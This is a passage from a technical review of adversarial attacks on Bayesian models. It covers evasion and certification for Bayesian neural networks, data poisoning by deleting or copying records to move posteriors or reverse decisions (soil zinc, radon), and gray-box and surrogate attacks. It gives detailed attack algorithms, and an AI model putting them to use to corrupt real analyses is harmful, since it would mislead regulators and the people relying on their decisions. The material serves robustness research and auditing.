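5. Increase the budget until the model fails. If it doesn't fail even under a very large budget, the attack is probably broken.
6. If gradients still fail, try a surrogate, a gradient-free search or a fixed set of posterior draws.
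7. Attack the uncertainty as well if the defender relies on it.

Feng and colleagues attacked a cats-and-dogs classifier that used Monte Carlo dropout. Because its gradients partly vanished, they first attacked the network with dropout switched off, then used the result as the starting point for an attack on the Bayesian model's uncertainty. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%.

### Certified bounds and the current state of the dispute

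A certificate can prove that no change within the budget alters the result, which even a careful attack cannot do. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* distinguishes two properties to certify. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability of drawing a network that resists every allowed change, while decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction.

To find a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, the method draws weights from the posterior and puts a small box around each draw. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs for all weights in the box and all inputs within the budget. If the worst output is acceptable, the whole box is safe. The lower bound is the total posterior probability of non-overlapping safe boxes.

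A high certified lower bound on the share of posterior draws that classify an input correctly under attack doesn't guarantee that the averaged prediction is correct. Suppose there are two classes, and under attack 90% of draws favor the true class with a probability of 51%, while the rest give it zero. The average is about 46%, so the model predicts the wrong class. The certificate also applies only to the approximate posterior in use, so a defender who redoes the inference needs a new one.

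Researchers have made these bounds tighter and faster to compute. *BNN-DP* improved the certified lower bound on Fashion MNIST by 93% on average over an earlier method and ran about a thousand times faster. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten et al., 2024) reported bounds up to 40% tighter than previous ones. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) concentrates on the worst-performing cases and also reports tighter bounds. Feng and colleagues point out that certified guarantees generally cover much smaller changes than standard attacks use.

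Useful certificates have also required changes to training. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) obtained the first non-trivial certificates for Bayesian networks by replacing the usual likelihood with one that accounts for attacks. Feng and colleagues object that the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. The objection is fair if the method is called ordinary Bayesian inference, but it may not matter to a defender who mainly wants robustness.

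In 2025, Arce and colleagues wrote that the vulnerability of Bayesian models was still debated, though their own attacks succeeded against small Bayesian networks. In a later paper that year, they trained variational networks against a probabilistic model of the attacker and no longer relied on averaging for protection.

The case for changing the posterior is clearest in linear regression, where approximation error can't explain the vulnerability. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) compared the standard posterior with one built to resist attacks. On real datasets, the robust posterior consistently had lower error under attack, and with some priors it also predicted better without an attack.

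## Why does the prior matter more when the training data are attacked?

An evasion attack does not change the defender's posterior, so an attacker who has the posterior can ignore the prior. After a poisoning attack, the defender computes a new posterior from the altered data and the same prior, and the attacker has to predict that new posterior.

As before, each record has a weight wᵢ, the number of copies of it that the defender sees. In the two-input regression, with xᵢ and yᵢ as the inputs and outcome of record i, the new posterior has precision and mean

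Λ_w = Λ_0 + Σ wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ/σ²

μ_w = Λ_w⁻¹(Λ_0μ_0 + Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ/σ²)

The attacker's weights apply only to the terms from the data, so the prior acts like a block of records that the attacker can't delete. With noise variance 1, a prior with variance 1 has about as much influence as one typical record, and a prior with variance 0.01 has about as much as 100.

Deleting records also raises the prior's share of the posterior. With 700 records, deleting 20 typical ones raises it from 1 part in 701 to 1 in 681, which hardly matters. With ten records, deleting five raises it from 1 part in 11 to 1 in 6.

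Carreau and colleagues repeated their house-price attack under four priors to test how much protection a strong prior gives. The attack used 30 changes aimed at the number-of-rooms coefficient. In each row of the table, the attacker knows the defender's prior.

| Defender's prior | Posterior mean before | Posterior mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 3.21 | 0.74 |
| Normal, very wide | 3.15 | 0.61 |
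| Normal, centred on 3.0, variance 0.1 | 3.14 | 0.67 |
| Normal, centred on 3.0, variance 0.01 | 3.10 | 1.38 |

They count this in favour of informative priors. But the narrow priors were centred close to the estimate from clean data, which is the best case for the defender. A narrow prior centred on zero would have helped the attacker by pulling the estimate towards zero.

### Which records to delete and which to copy

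The attacker wants the altered posterior p_w to be close to a target p_A. Carreau and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a weighted posterior becomes

KL(p_A ‖ p_w) = log Z(w) − Σ wᵢ E_A[log p(dᵢ | θ)] + constant

E_A is an average over the target, and Z(w) is the constant that makes the altered posterior add up to one. It is the integral of the prior times every record's likelihood raised to the power wᵢ. Differentiating log Z(w) with respect to wᵢ gives the average of log p(dᵢ | θ) under the altered posterior, so the gradient is

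∂KL/∂wᵢ = E_w[log p(dᵢ | θ)] − E_A[log p(dᵢ | θ)]

If this is positive, the record fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, so the attacker should delete it. If this is negative, the attacker should copy the record.

The prior doesn't appear in this formula, but the attacker still needs it to draw samples from p_w. With those samples and a set drawn from the target, the attacker can estimate the gradient for every record at once, without a formula for the target's density.

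For example, Carreau and colleagues generated 100 records from a line with intercept 0.5, slope 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker wants to make the slope zero and keep everything else the same. If the clean posterior is centred on the true values, a record at x = 2, y = 1.6 is 0.5 from the current line and 1.1 from the target line. Its gradient is (1.1² − 0.5²)/(2 × 0.25), or about 1.9, so it is a good record to delete. A record at x = 2, y = 0.4 has a gradient of about −1, so it is a good record to copy. A record at x = 0 is equally far from both lines, so it is no use to the attacker.

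Changing 20 records moved the posterior most of the way to the target, and changing 30 made the two means almost identical. The attack depended on noise in the data. When Carreau and colleagues made the noise very small, ten changes had almost no effect, because every record supported the same slope.

### From fractions of a record to whole ones

Trying every combination of deletions and copies is out of the question. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to delete just 20 records out of 100. The attacker therefore pretends that weights can be fractions and uses projected gradient descent on them:

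1. Start with every weight at 1.
2. Draw parameters from the current altered posterior and from the target, and estimate the gradient.
3. Move the weights against the gradient.
4. Project them back to the nearest allowed point. No weight may be negative or above a limit L, and the total distance of the weights from 1 may not exceed the budget B.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the divergence stops falling, then round the weights to whole numbers.

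The relaxed problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. Carreau and colleagues also prove that the weights converge to the best fractional solution at a rate of 1/t after t steps, but one of their conditions rules out redundancy among the records' log-likelihoods. Their regression doesn't meet this condition because, with two coefficients and an unknown noise variance, all 100 log-likelihoods are combinations of seven functions, so many sets of weights can be equally good.

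Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number could exceed the budget, so the attacker makes only the most clear-cut changes. Suppose B = 2 and the search ends with weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.45 on three records and 1 on the rest. Rounding would delete all three records, but the budget allows only two deletions, so the attacker deletes the first two and keeps the third.

Rounding can also waste the budget. If the search spreads a budget of 20 over 50 records and gives each a weight of 0.6, every weight rounds back to 1 and the data stay unchanged. In the 100-record regression, rounding weakened the attacks more at larger budgets, and beyond 40 changes some attacks became less effective as the budget grew. An attacker can instead change one whole record at a time and re-estimate the gradient after each change. This avoids rounding but usually takes more rounds of sampling.

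On a large server, the longest house-price attack took under three minutes, and an attack on a trial of microcredit in Mexico, with 16,560 businesses, took about the same. The clean microcredit data gave an average effect on profit of −4.71, with a 95% interval that included zero. After 20 deletions and copies, the estimate was 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. The prior was so wide that it had almost no influence on either result, so a rough guess at it would probably have been enough for the attacker.

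### Aiming at a few features of the posterior

The Kullback–Leibler target has to cover every parameter, including those the attacker doesn't care about. In the microcredit data, deleting one extreme outlier sharply raises the estimated effect. But when the attack was allowed one deletion and given a moderate target, it did not delete the outlier, because doing so would also have changed the estimated noise and moved the posterior as a whole further from the target.

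Naveiro and colleagues remove this restriction by measuring distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the largest gap between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over a chosen set of functions. The attacker chooses the set through a kernel k(θ, θ′), which scores the similarity of two parameter values. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E_ww[k(θ, θ′)] − 2E_wA[k(θ, θ′)] + E_AA[k(θ, θ′)]

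The subscripts give the distributions from which θ and θ′ are independently drawn. With a bell-shaped kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With k(θ, θ′) = h(θ)h(θ′), where h is a single feature such as one coefficient, it simplifies to

MMD² = (E_w[h] − E_A[h])²

The attacker now has to specify only the desired average of h. To control several features, the attacker sums one such term for each.

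The gradient follows from the effect of a weight on an average. Raising wᵢ slightly shifts the posterior towards parameter values that make record i more likely, which changes the average of h at the rate

∂E_w[h]/∂wᵢ = Cov_w(h(θ), log p(dᵢ | θ))

The gradient of MMD² is therefore 2(E_w[h] − E_A[h]) times this covariance. If E_w[h] is higher than E_A[h], the attacker deletes records whose likelihood tends to be high when h is high.

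In the two-input regression, the covariance for the coefficients is Λ_w⁻¹xᵢrᵢ/σ², where rᵢ is the record's outcome minus the prediction. A record has a large influence if it has both unusual inputs and a surprising outcome. With 700 records, a record with inputs (2, 0) and an outcome 2 above the prediction raises the first coefficient by about 0.006. Deleting seven such records would lower it by about 0.04, or one posterior standard deviation.

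Naming fewer features makes the target easier to reach but gives the attacker less control over side effects. Naveiro and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated records whose two inputs had a correlation of 0.8, trying to move the first coefficient from 2 to 0. With 100 changes, the one-feature attack succeeded but also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attack with a bell-shaped kernel and a full target lowered the first coefficient only to about 0.5 and left the second near −0.6. A defender who expected the second coefficient to be negative would be more likely to notice the one-feature attack. When the correlation was 0.2, the two attacks moved the first coefficient equally far.

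The new objective is generally not convex, so the search may stop at a mediocre attack. The convergence proof also assumes independent draws from the exact posterior, which Markov chains don't provide. Any evidence that the attack works on real data therefore has to come from the results of the two tests.

### Hiding the effect of flooding on soil

One test uses 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. A regulator models the logarithm of the zinc concentration using distance from the river, elevation, organic matter and an indicator for frequent flooding, plus a term for correlation between nearby sites. The clean data give a flooding effect of 0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer who wants to build on the flood plain would prefer an estimate of zero, but can change the data only by deleting samples.

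Deleting 20 samples lowered the effect to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. This was one of the best runs at that budget, though Naveiro and colleagues report that both methods based on fractional weights brought the effect close to zero on average. The interval widened only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51, so the attack worked by moving the estimate.

The deleted samples were spread along the river and included sites that flood often and sites that don't. A simpler attack, which scored each site separately by how strongly it supported a flooding effect and deleted the top 20, did much worse. Ranking the records once by their gradients also failed to reach zero, even with 40 deletions, because the ranking becomes outdated as the posterior changes.

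The regulator's prior for the flooding coefficient has a standard deviation of 10 and supplies only about 1/6,700 of the coefficient's precision, so guessing a different wide prior would have weakened the attack very little. The priors on the spatial term are harder to dismiss because the 152 samples provide less information about how quickly similarity fades with distance.

### Reversing a decision about radon

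An attacker can target a decision in the same way, because a Bayesian defender picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is an average over the posterior. For each rival action, the attacker sets h to that action's utility minus the desired action's utility. The defender picks the desired action when the posterior average of every h is below zero, so the attacker aims for a value slightly below zero for each.

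In the earlier radon example, deleting 7 of the survey's 919 homes lowered the expected health cost for one house from 2,188 to 1,976. That put it just below the removal cost of 2,000 and reversed the regulator's decision. The attacker had aimed for 1,950 to leave a small margin. The house was in Lake County, Minnesota, which Naveiro and colleagues chose because the decision there was already fairly close.

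The seven homes the attacker deleted were in five counties other than Lake County. The regulator's model gives each county its own radon level, drawn from a distribution that depends on the uranium in the county's soil. The model learns this distribution from all 85 counties, and the distribution works like a prior for each of them. Deleting the seven homes therefore changed, in effect, the prior for Lake County without changing any of its data.

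The deletions lowered the expected cost partly by lowering the county's predicted radon level and partly by narrowing the spread of the prediction. The spread matters because the health cost rises exponentially with the logarithm of the radon level, so a few very bad outcomes account for much of the average. If the logarithm has mean m and variance v, the expected cost is roughly proportional to exp(m + v/2), and the attack had to lower m + v/2 by only about 0.1.

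The prior matters most in a poisoning attack when it links the counties, because deleting homes in other counties can then change the estimate for Lake County. An attacker who treated the counties as unrelated would expect those deletions to affect Lake County only through the estimates of the few quantities all counties share, such as the noise.

### Attackers who know less

Carreau and colleagues and Naveiro and colleagues both design their attacks for a white-box attacker. The closest either comes to a gray-box attack is the house-price test in which the attacker assumed the wrong prior. The wrong prior moved the coefficient slightly further than the correct one did. However, both attacks aimed to minimise the divergence from a full target distribution, and the correct prior did slightly better at this, reducing the divergence from 96.1 to 22.2, compared with 23.3 for the wrong prior.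 The margins of error overlap. The attacker in this test assumes a single prior and has no way to account for the possibility that it is wrong.

According to Naveiro and colleagues, *Posterior attraction with exponential-family likelihoods and their conjugate priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, 2026) extends the attack to an attacker who alters the values in the records instead of deleting or copying them. It covers conjugate models, in which the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior, and keeps the Kullback–Leibler target. In the two-input regression, raising one outcome by δ changes the posterior mean by Λ_n⁻¹xᵢδ/σ², which grows without limit as δ increases. The attack model therefore needs to limit the size of the changes as well as their number.

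*Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) describes a gray-box attack on models that infer a sequence of hidden states, such as whether a machine is faulty, from a sequence of observations. The attacker knows that the defender uses such a model but is unsure of its probabilities, and so puts a distribution on them. Each attempt to change an observation may also fail. The attacker picks the changes with the highest expected utility, given both kinds of uncertainty. *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (2024) covers both white-box and gray-box attacks on models in which all the variables are jointly normal.

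The attack on hidden states leaves the model's parameters fixed, so it isn't poisoning in the strict sense. The prior matters for a similar reason, though, because the defender combines altered observations with unaltered beliefs about the states. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm 80% of the time when a machine is faulty and 10% of the time when it isn't, and the defender stops the machine if the probability of a fault is above 5%. An attacker replaces an alarm with silence. If the defender's prior probability of a fault is 10%, the silence lowers it to 2.4% and the machine keeps running. If the prior is 30%, the silence lowers it only to 8.7%, so the defender still stops the machine and the attack fails.

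### Using the attack as an audit

Defenders can run these attacks on their own data to test how fragile a conclusion is. The regulator in the radon example could report that removing seven homes reverses the decision, which would be useful even if nobody had tampered with the survey. Naveiro and colleagues point out that the simplest deletion attack on a single posterior average is essentially an existing diagnostic by Broderick, Giordano and Meager, which ranks records by their influence on a conclusion. Carreau and colleagues suggest using the prior as the attack's target, which would identify the records responsible for most of what the defender learned from the data.

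A successful audit gives an upper limit on the number of records needed to reverse a conclusion, but a failed one proves little because a better search might still succeed. An audit also can't show that someone has already deleted records, since it starts from whatever data the defender has. Removing duplicates stops attacks that copy records, though it may also discard genuine repeats. It would not have stopped the soil and radon attacks, which only deleted records.

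## What problem does an attacker solve who knows only part of the model?

A gray-box attacker must choose one change without knowing exactly which model will process it. The usual approach from decision theory is to assign a probability to each model the defender might be using, then pick the change that does best on average. In *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, Caballero, LaRosa, Fisher and Tarokh write out the white-box problem and this averaged version for the same model, so a reader can compare them term by term.

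The defender models several quantities with a multivariate Gaussian, a normal distribution in many dimensions with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The defender observes some, Z, and predicts the others, Y. In one example, Z is the house prices in 11 Arizona counties and Y is the prices in the other four.

This defender estimates μ and Σ from past data and then treats them as known, so the defender has no prior or posterior over them. The only distribution over μ and Σ is the attacker's belief about which Gaussian the defender fitted. The paper calls this belief the attacker's prior.

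### The white-box problem

Let z be the true observed values and z′ the altered ones that reach the defender. (The paper uses the two symbols the other way round.) From z, the defender predicts that Y is normal, with

mean μ_Y + Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹(z − μ_Z) and covariance Σ_YY − Σ_YZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZY

The subscripts denote blocks of μ and Σ. The covariance doesn't depend on z, so the attacker can change the prediction but not its stated uncertainty.

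The attacker has no target and simply wants the altered prediction to be far from the honest one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both predictions have the same covariance, so the divergence depends only on how far the mean moves:

KL = ½(z′ − z)ᵀ Q (z′ − z), where Q = Λ_ZY Λ_YY⁻¹ Λ_YZ

Λ is the precision matrix, the inverse of Σ. The disruption matrix Q gives the squared shift in the prediction, in units of the defender's predictive spread. For one observed and one unobserved quantity, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ between them, Q is ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

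The attacker also wants the altered values to look ordinary, so the objective includes a penalty for values far from the mean μ_Z. Leaving out constants, the attacker maximises

w₁(z′ − z)ᵀ Q (z′ − z) − w₂(z′ − μ_Z)ᵀ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ (z′ − μ_Z)

subject to a limit on how far each value can move. To put the two parts on a similar scale, the attacker divides each weight by the best value that part could reach alone. The main tests then weight them equally.

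The disruption term grows in both directions away from z, so raising a value and lowering it can both be good attacks, and a search can stop at the worse one. This kind of problem is computationally hard in general, but with 11 values to alter, a commercial optimiser found a good solution in under a second, though without a guarantee that it was the best.

### The gray-box problem

An attacker who doesn't know μ and Σ maximises the expectation of the same formula, averaged over the belief. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues mostly use a normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard choice for an unknown mean and covariance. Its scale matrix Ψ sets the typical covariance, and its degrees of freedom ν say how sure the attacker is of it. With this belief, the expected disruption matrix is

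E[Q] = (ν − |Y|) Ω_ZY Ω_YY⁻¹ Ω_YZ + |Y| Ω_ZZ

where Ω is the inverse of Ψ and |Y| is the number of unobserved quantities. The first term is a multiple of the disruption matrix for the attacker's average model. The second term, |Y|Ω_ZZ, comes entirely from the attacker's uncertainty, and it is there even if the average model is exactly right.

Suppose there is one observed quantity, Z, and one unobserved quantity, Y, and that in the average model both have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. In that model Q is 0, because Z carries no information about Y and altering Z would be pointless. With ν = 4 and Ψ equal to the identity, the attacker's belief averages to this model, but E[Q] is 1.

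An example with only two candidate models shows why. Suppose the attacker thinks the correlation is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6. These values average to zero, but Q is 0.56 under both. Raising z by 1 will shift the prediction up or down by 0.6. Either direction suits an attacker who only wants disruption, and squaring the shift keeps the two cases from cancelling.

In the gray-box problem, the extra term is positive for every possible change to the observed values, so every observation looks worth attacking. This can badly mislead the attacker when there is only one unobserved quantity, because Q in the white-box problem then depends on changes in only one direction, and any change at right angles to it does not affect the prediction.

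Uncertainty has the opposite effect on an attacker who wants a specific change in the prediction. Suppose the attacker in the two-model example wants to raise the prediction by exactly 0.3 and minimises the squared distance from that target. If the attacker knew the correlation was 0.6, raising z by 0.5 would achieve this. When the sign is unknown, changing z by d gives an average squared distance of 0.36d² + 0.09, which is smallest at d = 0, so the attacker's best choice is to leave the input unchanged. Learning the sign would therefore help this attacker a lot, though it would not help one who only wants disruption.

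### How much uncertainty it takes

Because Ω_ZZ is itself the sum of a disruption matrix and Ψ_ZZ⁻¹, the formula for E[Q] can be rearranged to separate what the attacker knows from what the uncertainty adds:

E[Q] = ν Ω_ZY Ω_YY⁻¹ Ω_YZ + |Y| Ψ_ZZ⁻¹

The added part now has the same form as the plausibility penalty. It rewards moving away from the true values in the same directions that the penalty discourages, so the two partly offset each other.

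The table shows this calculation for the 15 counties, four of which are unobserved. In every row, the mean of the attacker's belief about the covariance is correct, and the rows differ only in how certain the attacker is.

| Degrees of freedom ν | Multiple of the true Q | Added multiple of Σ_ZZ⁻¹ | Multiple of the true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| 36 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 116 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 1.12 |

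The multiples exceed 1 because the objective uses inverse covariances, and the average of an inverse is larger than the inverse of the average. Rescaling the weights removes most of this inflation but can't remove the added term. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues use ν = 17, the smallest whole number for which the average covariance exists, so their attacker is about as unsure as this kind of belief allows.

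The same calculation works for a Bayesian defender. In the two-input regression with 700 records, the predictive variance is close to 1 everywhere, so Q is close to μ_nμ_nᵀ, which has eigenvalue 5 along μ_n and 0 perpendicular to it. An attacker who knows the process that generated the data but hasn't seen the records can predict each entry of μ_n with a standard deviation of about 0.04. This uncertainty adds only about 0.0014 to the expected Q in each direction, so the gray-box attack is almost the same as the white-box one. With ten records, it would add roughly 0.1.

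### Two ways to compute the attack

In the first method, sample average approximation, the attacker draws J models from the belief, averages their objectives, and optimises the average. Each objective is quadratic in z′, so the average is too, and the final optimisation is no harder with 10,000 models than with one.

The second method, stochastic gradient ascent, draws a new model at every step and moves z′ along that model's gradient. The basic version rescales each sampled gradient to length 1, which can move the search in the wrong direction. For example, sampled gradients of 10 and −1 average 4.5, but after rescaling they become 1 and −1, which average 0.

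*Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2001) describes the same choice for optimisation under uncertainty in general. With a fixed sample, the error usually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so one more correct digit takes 100 times as many draws. The solution can converge much faster if the optimum is sharp, meaning that the objective gets worse at least in proportion to the distance from it. An attack often has this property for values pushed to their limits, because the attacker would push them further if allowed.

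A small sample also makes the attack look better than it is, because the optimiser fits it only to the cases in the sample. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) explains this bias for optimisation in general and reports that it can shrink slowly and remain significant in large samples. An attacker who tunes a change to 25 models should therefore test it on new draws, as Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues do with 10,000 simulations for each attack.

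For the normal-inverse-Wishart belief, the attacker doesn't need to sample. The terms linear in z′ have convenient expectations, although Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues say they don't. The linear part of the disruption is −2Qz in the notation used here, and the attacker knows z, so its expectation is −2E[Q]z. In the penalty, the belief about μ_Z has the same centre whatever Σ is, so the expectation of Σ_ZZ⁻¹μ_Z is E[Σ_ZZ⁻¹] times that centre. Their paper gives formulas for both E[Q] and E[Σ_ZZ⁻¹]. The attacker can therefore write down the gray-box objective exactly and solve it like the white-box one. Sampling is still useful for beliefs without such formulas.

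### House prices in Arizona

In the first test, the defender fits a Gaussian to monthly house-price indices for all 15 Arizona counties from May 2016 to February 2023. The defender then uses it to estimate January 2000 prices in the four counties that had no index at the time. The attacker can change each of the 11 known prices by up to $15,000.

The white-box attack moved eight prices by the full amount allowed, some up and some down, and the other three by less. The estimate for Cochise County rose from $45,000 to $75,000, and the one for Apache County fell from $109,000 to $77,000. The gray-box attacker, whose belief about the model was right on average, sampled 10,000 models and chose prices within about $600 of the white-box ones. With only 25 models, the attacker still moved the same eight prices to the same limits, as one would expect from a sharp optimum.

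The table shows the divergence each attack caused in the defender's true model. The beliefs below the second row come from a separate test with 1,000 sampled models.

| Attack | Divergence |
|---|---|
| White-box | 255 |
| Gray-box, belief right on average | 257 |
| Gray-box, right on average and slightly more certain | 258 |
| Gray-box, each county given extra independent variation | 58 |
| Gray-box, average prices halved and covariance quartered | 310 |
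| Gray-box, average prices doubled and covariance cut to a tenth | 38 |
| Random noise | 109 |

Attacks based on two of the four altered beliefs did worse than random noise. In the one that scored 58, the attacker thought each county's price also varied independently, with a standard deviation of about $71,000. This extra variation hides the close relationships between counties that the attack exploits. The attacker raised the prices in Pima, Mohave and Graham counties, whereas the white-box attacker lowered them.

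The last two gray-box beliefs have the right correlations between counties, so the difference between 310 and 38 probably comes mainly from the means. Arizona prices were much lower in 2000 than in 2016–2023. An attacker who halves the model's average prices will think the true 2000 prices look fairly ordinary, so the plausibility penalty has little effect and the attacker concentrates on disruption. An attacker who doubles the averages faces a stronger penalty, which pushes the attack towards prices that the defender would not find typical.

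A divergence of 310 doesn't make that attack better than the white-box one. The white-box attacker could also have caused more disruption, but only by choosing less plausible prices, and judged that not worthwhile. For the same reason, the gap between 257 and 255 doesn't show that one attack is better than the other. Under the true model, the attacker's objective was −0.114 for the white-box attack, −0.233 for noise and −0.427 for the honest data. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues score the gray-box attacks by the expected objective instead, so those scores can't be compared with these.

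Divergence is also a poor guide to the harm done. One badly tuned run of stochastic gradient ascent lowered all 11 prices by almost the full $15,000. The divergence was only 3.9, because prices in different counties usually fall together. Yet the estimates for the four unobserved counties fell by $6,000 to $16,000. A homeowner hoping for a lower tax assessment might prefer that to the white-box result.

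The divergences are large partly because of the defender's model. A divergence of 255 corresponds to a shift of about 23 standard deviations in one dimension, so the model's uncertainty about the unobserved counties must be extremely small. The model has 135 parameters, fitted to 82 months of data that the defender treats as independent, although each month resembles the last. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues concede that this assumption is probably unwise. A more cautious defender would report wider uncertainty, so the same changes would produce a smaller divergence.

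### The interest rate on a loan

In the second test, the defender uses linear regression to predict the interest rate on a loan from seven facts about the borrower and the loan, and the attacker can change each fact by up to 10%. For the chosen borrower, the model predicts 12.7% without an attack. The white-box attack lowers the prediction to 12.1%, while the gray-box attack, using 10,000 sampled models, lowers it only to 12.5%.

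The gray-box attacker's belief is centred on the true values for the regression coefficients and the distribution of the seven predictors, but not for the noise variance. The attacker expects a variance of about 0.67, while the reported divergence and change in rate imply a true value of about 26. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues nevertheless describe the belief as centred on the true model, and take the gap between white-box and gray-box results as a sign of how much full knowledge helps the attacker.

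The larger problem is how vague the belief is. It gives each coefficient a variance equal to the noise variance, or a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points per unit. Income is in thousands of dollars, so the attacker thinks that a $9,000 change in income could easily move the rate by 7 points, up or down. Working out the expectation gives

E[Q] = 2ββᵀ + I

where β is the vector of true coefficients and I is the identity matrix. The true disruption matrix is about ββᵀ/26. For the attack the gray-box attacker chose, the identity term is over 2,000 times as large as the other one. The attacker is in effect maximising the squared size of the change, with almost no regard to whether it affects the rate. The expected divergence is about 80, and the actual divergence was 0.00055.

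The identity term rewards raising a value as much as lowering it, so small random differences in sampling can determine which the attacker does. With 500 or 10,000 sampled models, the attack lowered the borrower's credit balance by the full 10%. With 2,500, it raised the balance by the full 10% and had almost no effect on the interest rate.

Random noise caused a divergence of 0.0047, more than eight times that of the gray-box attack. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues reply that all their attacks beat noise on the objective, which also counts plausibility. Their figures support this only for the white-box attack, which scored −0.004 against −0.011 for noise. The gray-box scores again come from the expected objective, and the paper doesn't report the gray-box attack's score under the true model, which is needed to tell whether it beats noise.

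Even the white-box attack might not work in practice. The paper lists the last two predictors as the percentage of credit lines without a missed payment (28.0) and the loan amount (92.9). These values look swapped, since a $28,000 loan to someone with a 92.9% payment record is much more likely than the reverse. If so, the white-box attack sets the payment record to 102.2%, which is impossible.

The paper concludes that an attacker would gain from recruiting an insider at the lender, and that hiding a model's parameters may itself be a defence. The loan result fits that conclusion, but mostly for an attacker who initially knows very little about the coefficients. In the house-price test, an attacker with the right averages gained almost nothing from knowing the exact model.

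### Tracking a moving object

The third test uses a model like those used in radar tracking. An object moves across a plane at roughly constant velocity, and a sensor reports its two coordinates at 11 moments. The defender infers the true path and speed from all 22 readings, and the attacker can change each reading by up to a fixed percentage.

The attacker with full knowledge chose differently depending on the weight given to disruption. At a low weight, the altered readings stayed close to the true ones. At higher weights and a 10% limit, the attack either changed the path while keeping a similar speed, or kept a similar path and made the object seem slower. The gray-box attacker always pushed the readings further north and less far east, at every weight and under both limits tested.

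Here too, the attacker's expected value for each unknown variance equalled the true variance. But the attacker's belief was an inverse-gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2, which makes the expected precision twice the true precision. Because the disruption formula depends on precisions, an attacker whose expected variances are all correct can still be wrong on average about what an attack will do.

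## How are gradient attacks extended to partial knowledge?

An attacker who doesn't know the prior or the training data can't sample from the defender's posterior. The attacker can instead guess what is missing, fit a surrogate model based on that guess, and attack the surrogate. The attack succeeds only if it transfers, meaning that the input computed on the surrogate also changes the defender's prediction. To avoid relying on one guess, the attacker can fit several candidate models and average over them.

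### Attacking one surrogate

An attacker can fit the surrogate with a guessed prior or similar records, or train it on the defender's answers to queries. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) takes the last approach against a classifier that has no gradient. It trains an ordinary neural network to reproduce the classifier's output probabilities for images of digits, by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and then runs standard gradient attacks on the copy. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a stricter definition of a transfer attack, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while computing the altered input.

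In linear regression, the effect of a wrong surrogate is easy to calculate. Let μ_s be the surrogate's posterior mean and μ_n the defender's. An attacker who wants to raise the prediction by α moves the input by αμ_s/‖μ_s‖², which raises the defender's prediction by

α (μ_s·μ_n) / ‖μ_s‖²

In the earlier ten-record example, an attacker who assumes a prior variance of 1/2 instead of 1 gets surrogate coefficients that are about 8% too small, so the attack overshoots the intended change by about 9%.

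An attacker who only wants the highest possible prediction needs less accuracy. They use the whole L2 budget in the direction of μ_s, so the length of μ_s doesn't matter. If μ_s and μ_n are 20 degrees apart, the attack still achieves 94% of the largest possible shift.

With neural networks, optimising an attack harder against the surrogate can make it transfer less well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on the image classifier ResNet-50 and tried them on other classifiers. A single step of the fast gradient sign method fooled ResNet-50 on 49% of images and a vision transformer on 12%. Ten smaller steps with the same limit on the total perturbation fooled ResNet-50 on almost every image but the transformer on only 7.5%, because the longer attack exploited weaknesses specific to ResNet-50.

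### Averaging over candidate models

In the supplement to their paper, Arce and colleagues propose an attack that uses several candidates, M₁ to M_K. Each has a weight qᵢ, the attacker's probability that the defender is using it. The attacker replaces the defender's posterior predictive distribution with the weighted average

p̄(y | x′) = Σ qᵢ ∫ pᵢ(y | x′, θ) p(θ | Mᵢ, D) dθ

and attacks this average with the same algorithms as before.

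For an attack on a point prediction, let Gᵢ(x′) be the expected value of g under candidate i, and let Ḡ(x′) = Σ qᵢGᵢ(x′). The attacker minimises (Ḡ(x′) − G*)², whose gradient is

2 (Ḡ(x′) − G*) · Σ qᵢEᵢ[∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) ∇log pᵢ(y | x′, θ)]

Eᵢ is an average over parameters drawn from candidate i's posterior and outcomes drawn from its likelihood. Algorithm 1 needs only one extra step, drawing a candidate with probability qᵢ before each draw of the parameters. Candidates must be drawn separately for each of the algorithm's two samples.

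If there are only a few candidates, the attacker can use all of them at every step and weight their results by qᵢ, which removes the noise from drawing candidates.

For an attack on the whole distribution, the gradient becomes

−E_y[ Σ qᵢEᵢ[∇pᵢ(y | x′, θ)] / Σ qᵢEᵢ[pᵢ(y | x′, θ)] ]

where Eᵢ now averages over parameters only. Both sums sit inside the ratio, so each parameter draw in the multilevel estimator needs its own draw of the candidate. If the attacker draws one candidate and uses it for the whole ratio, the search minimises a different objective.

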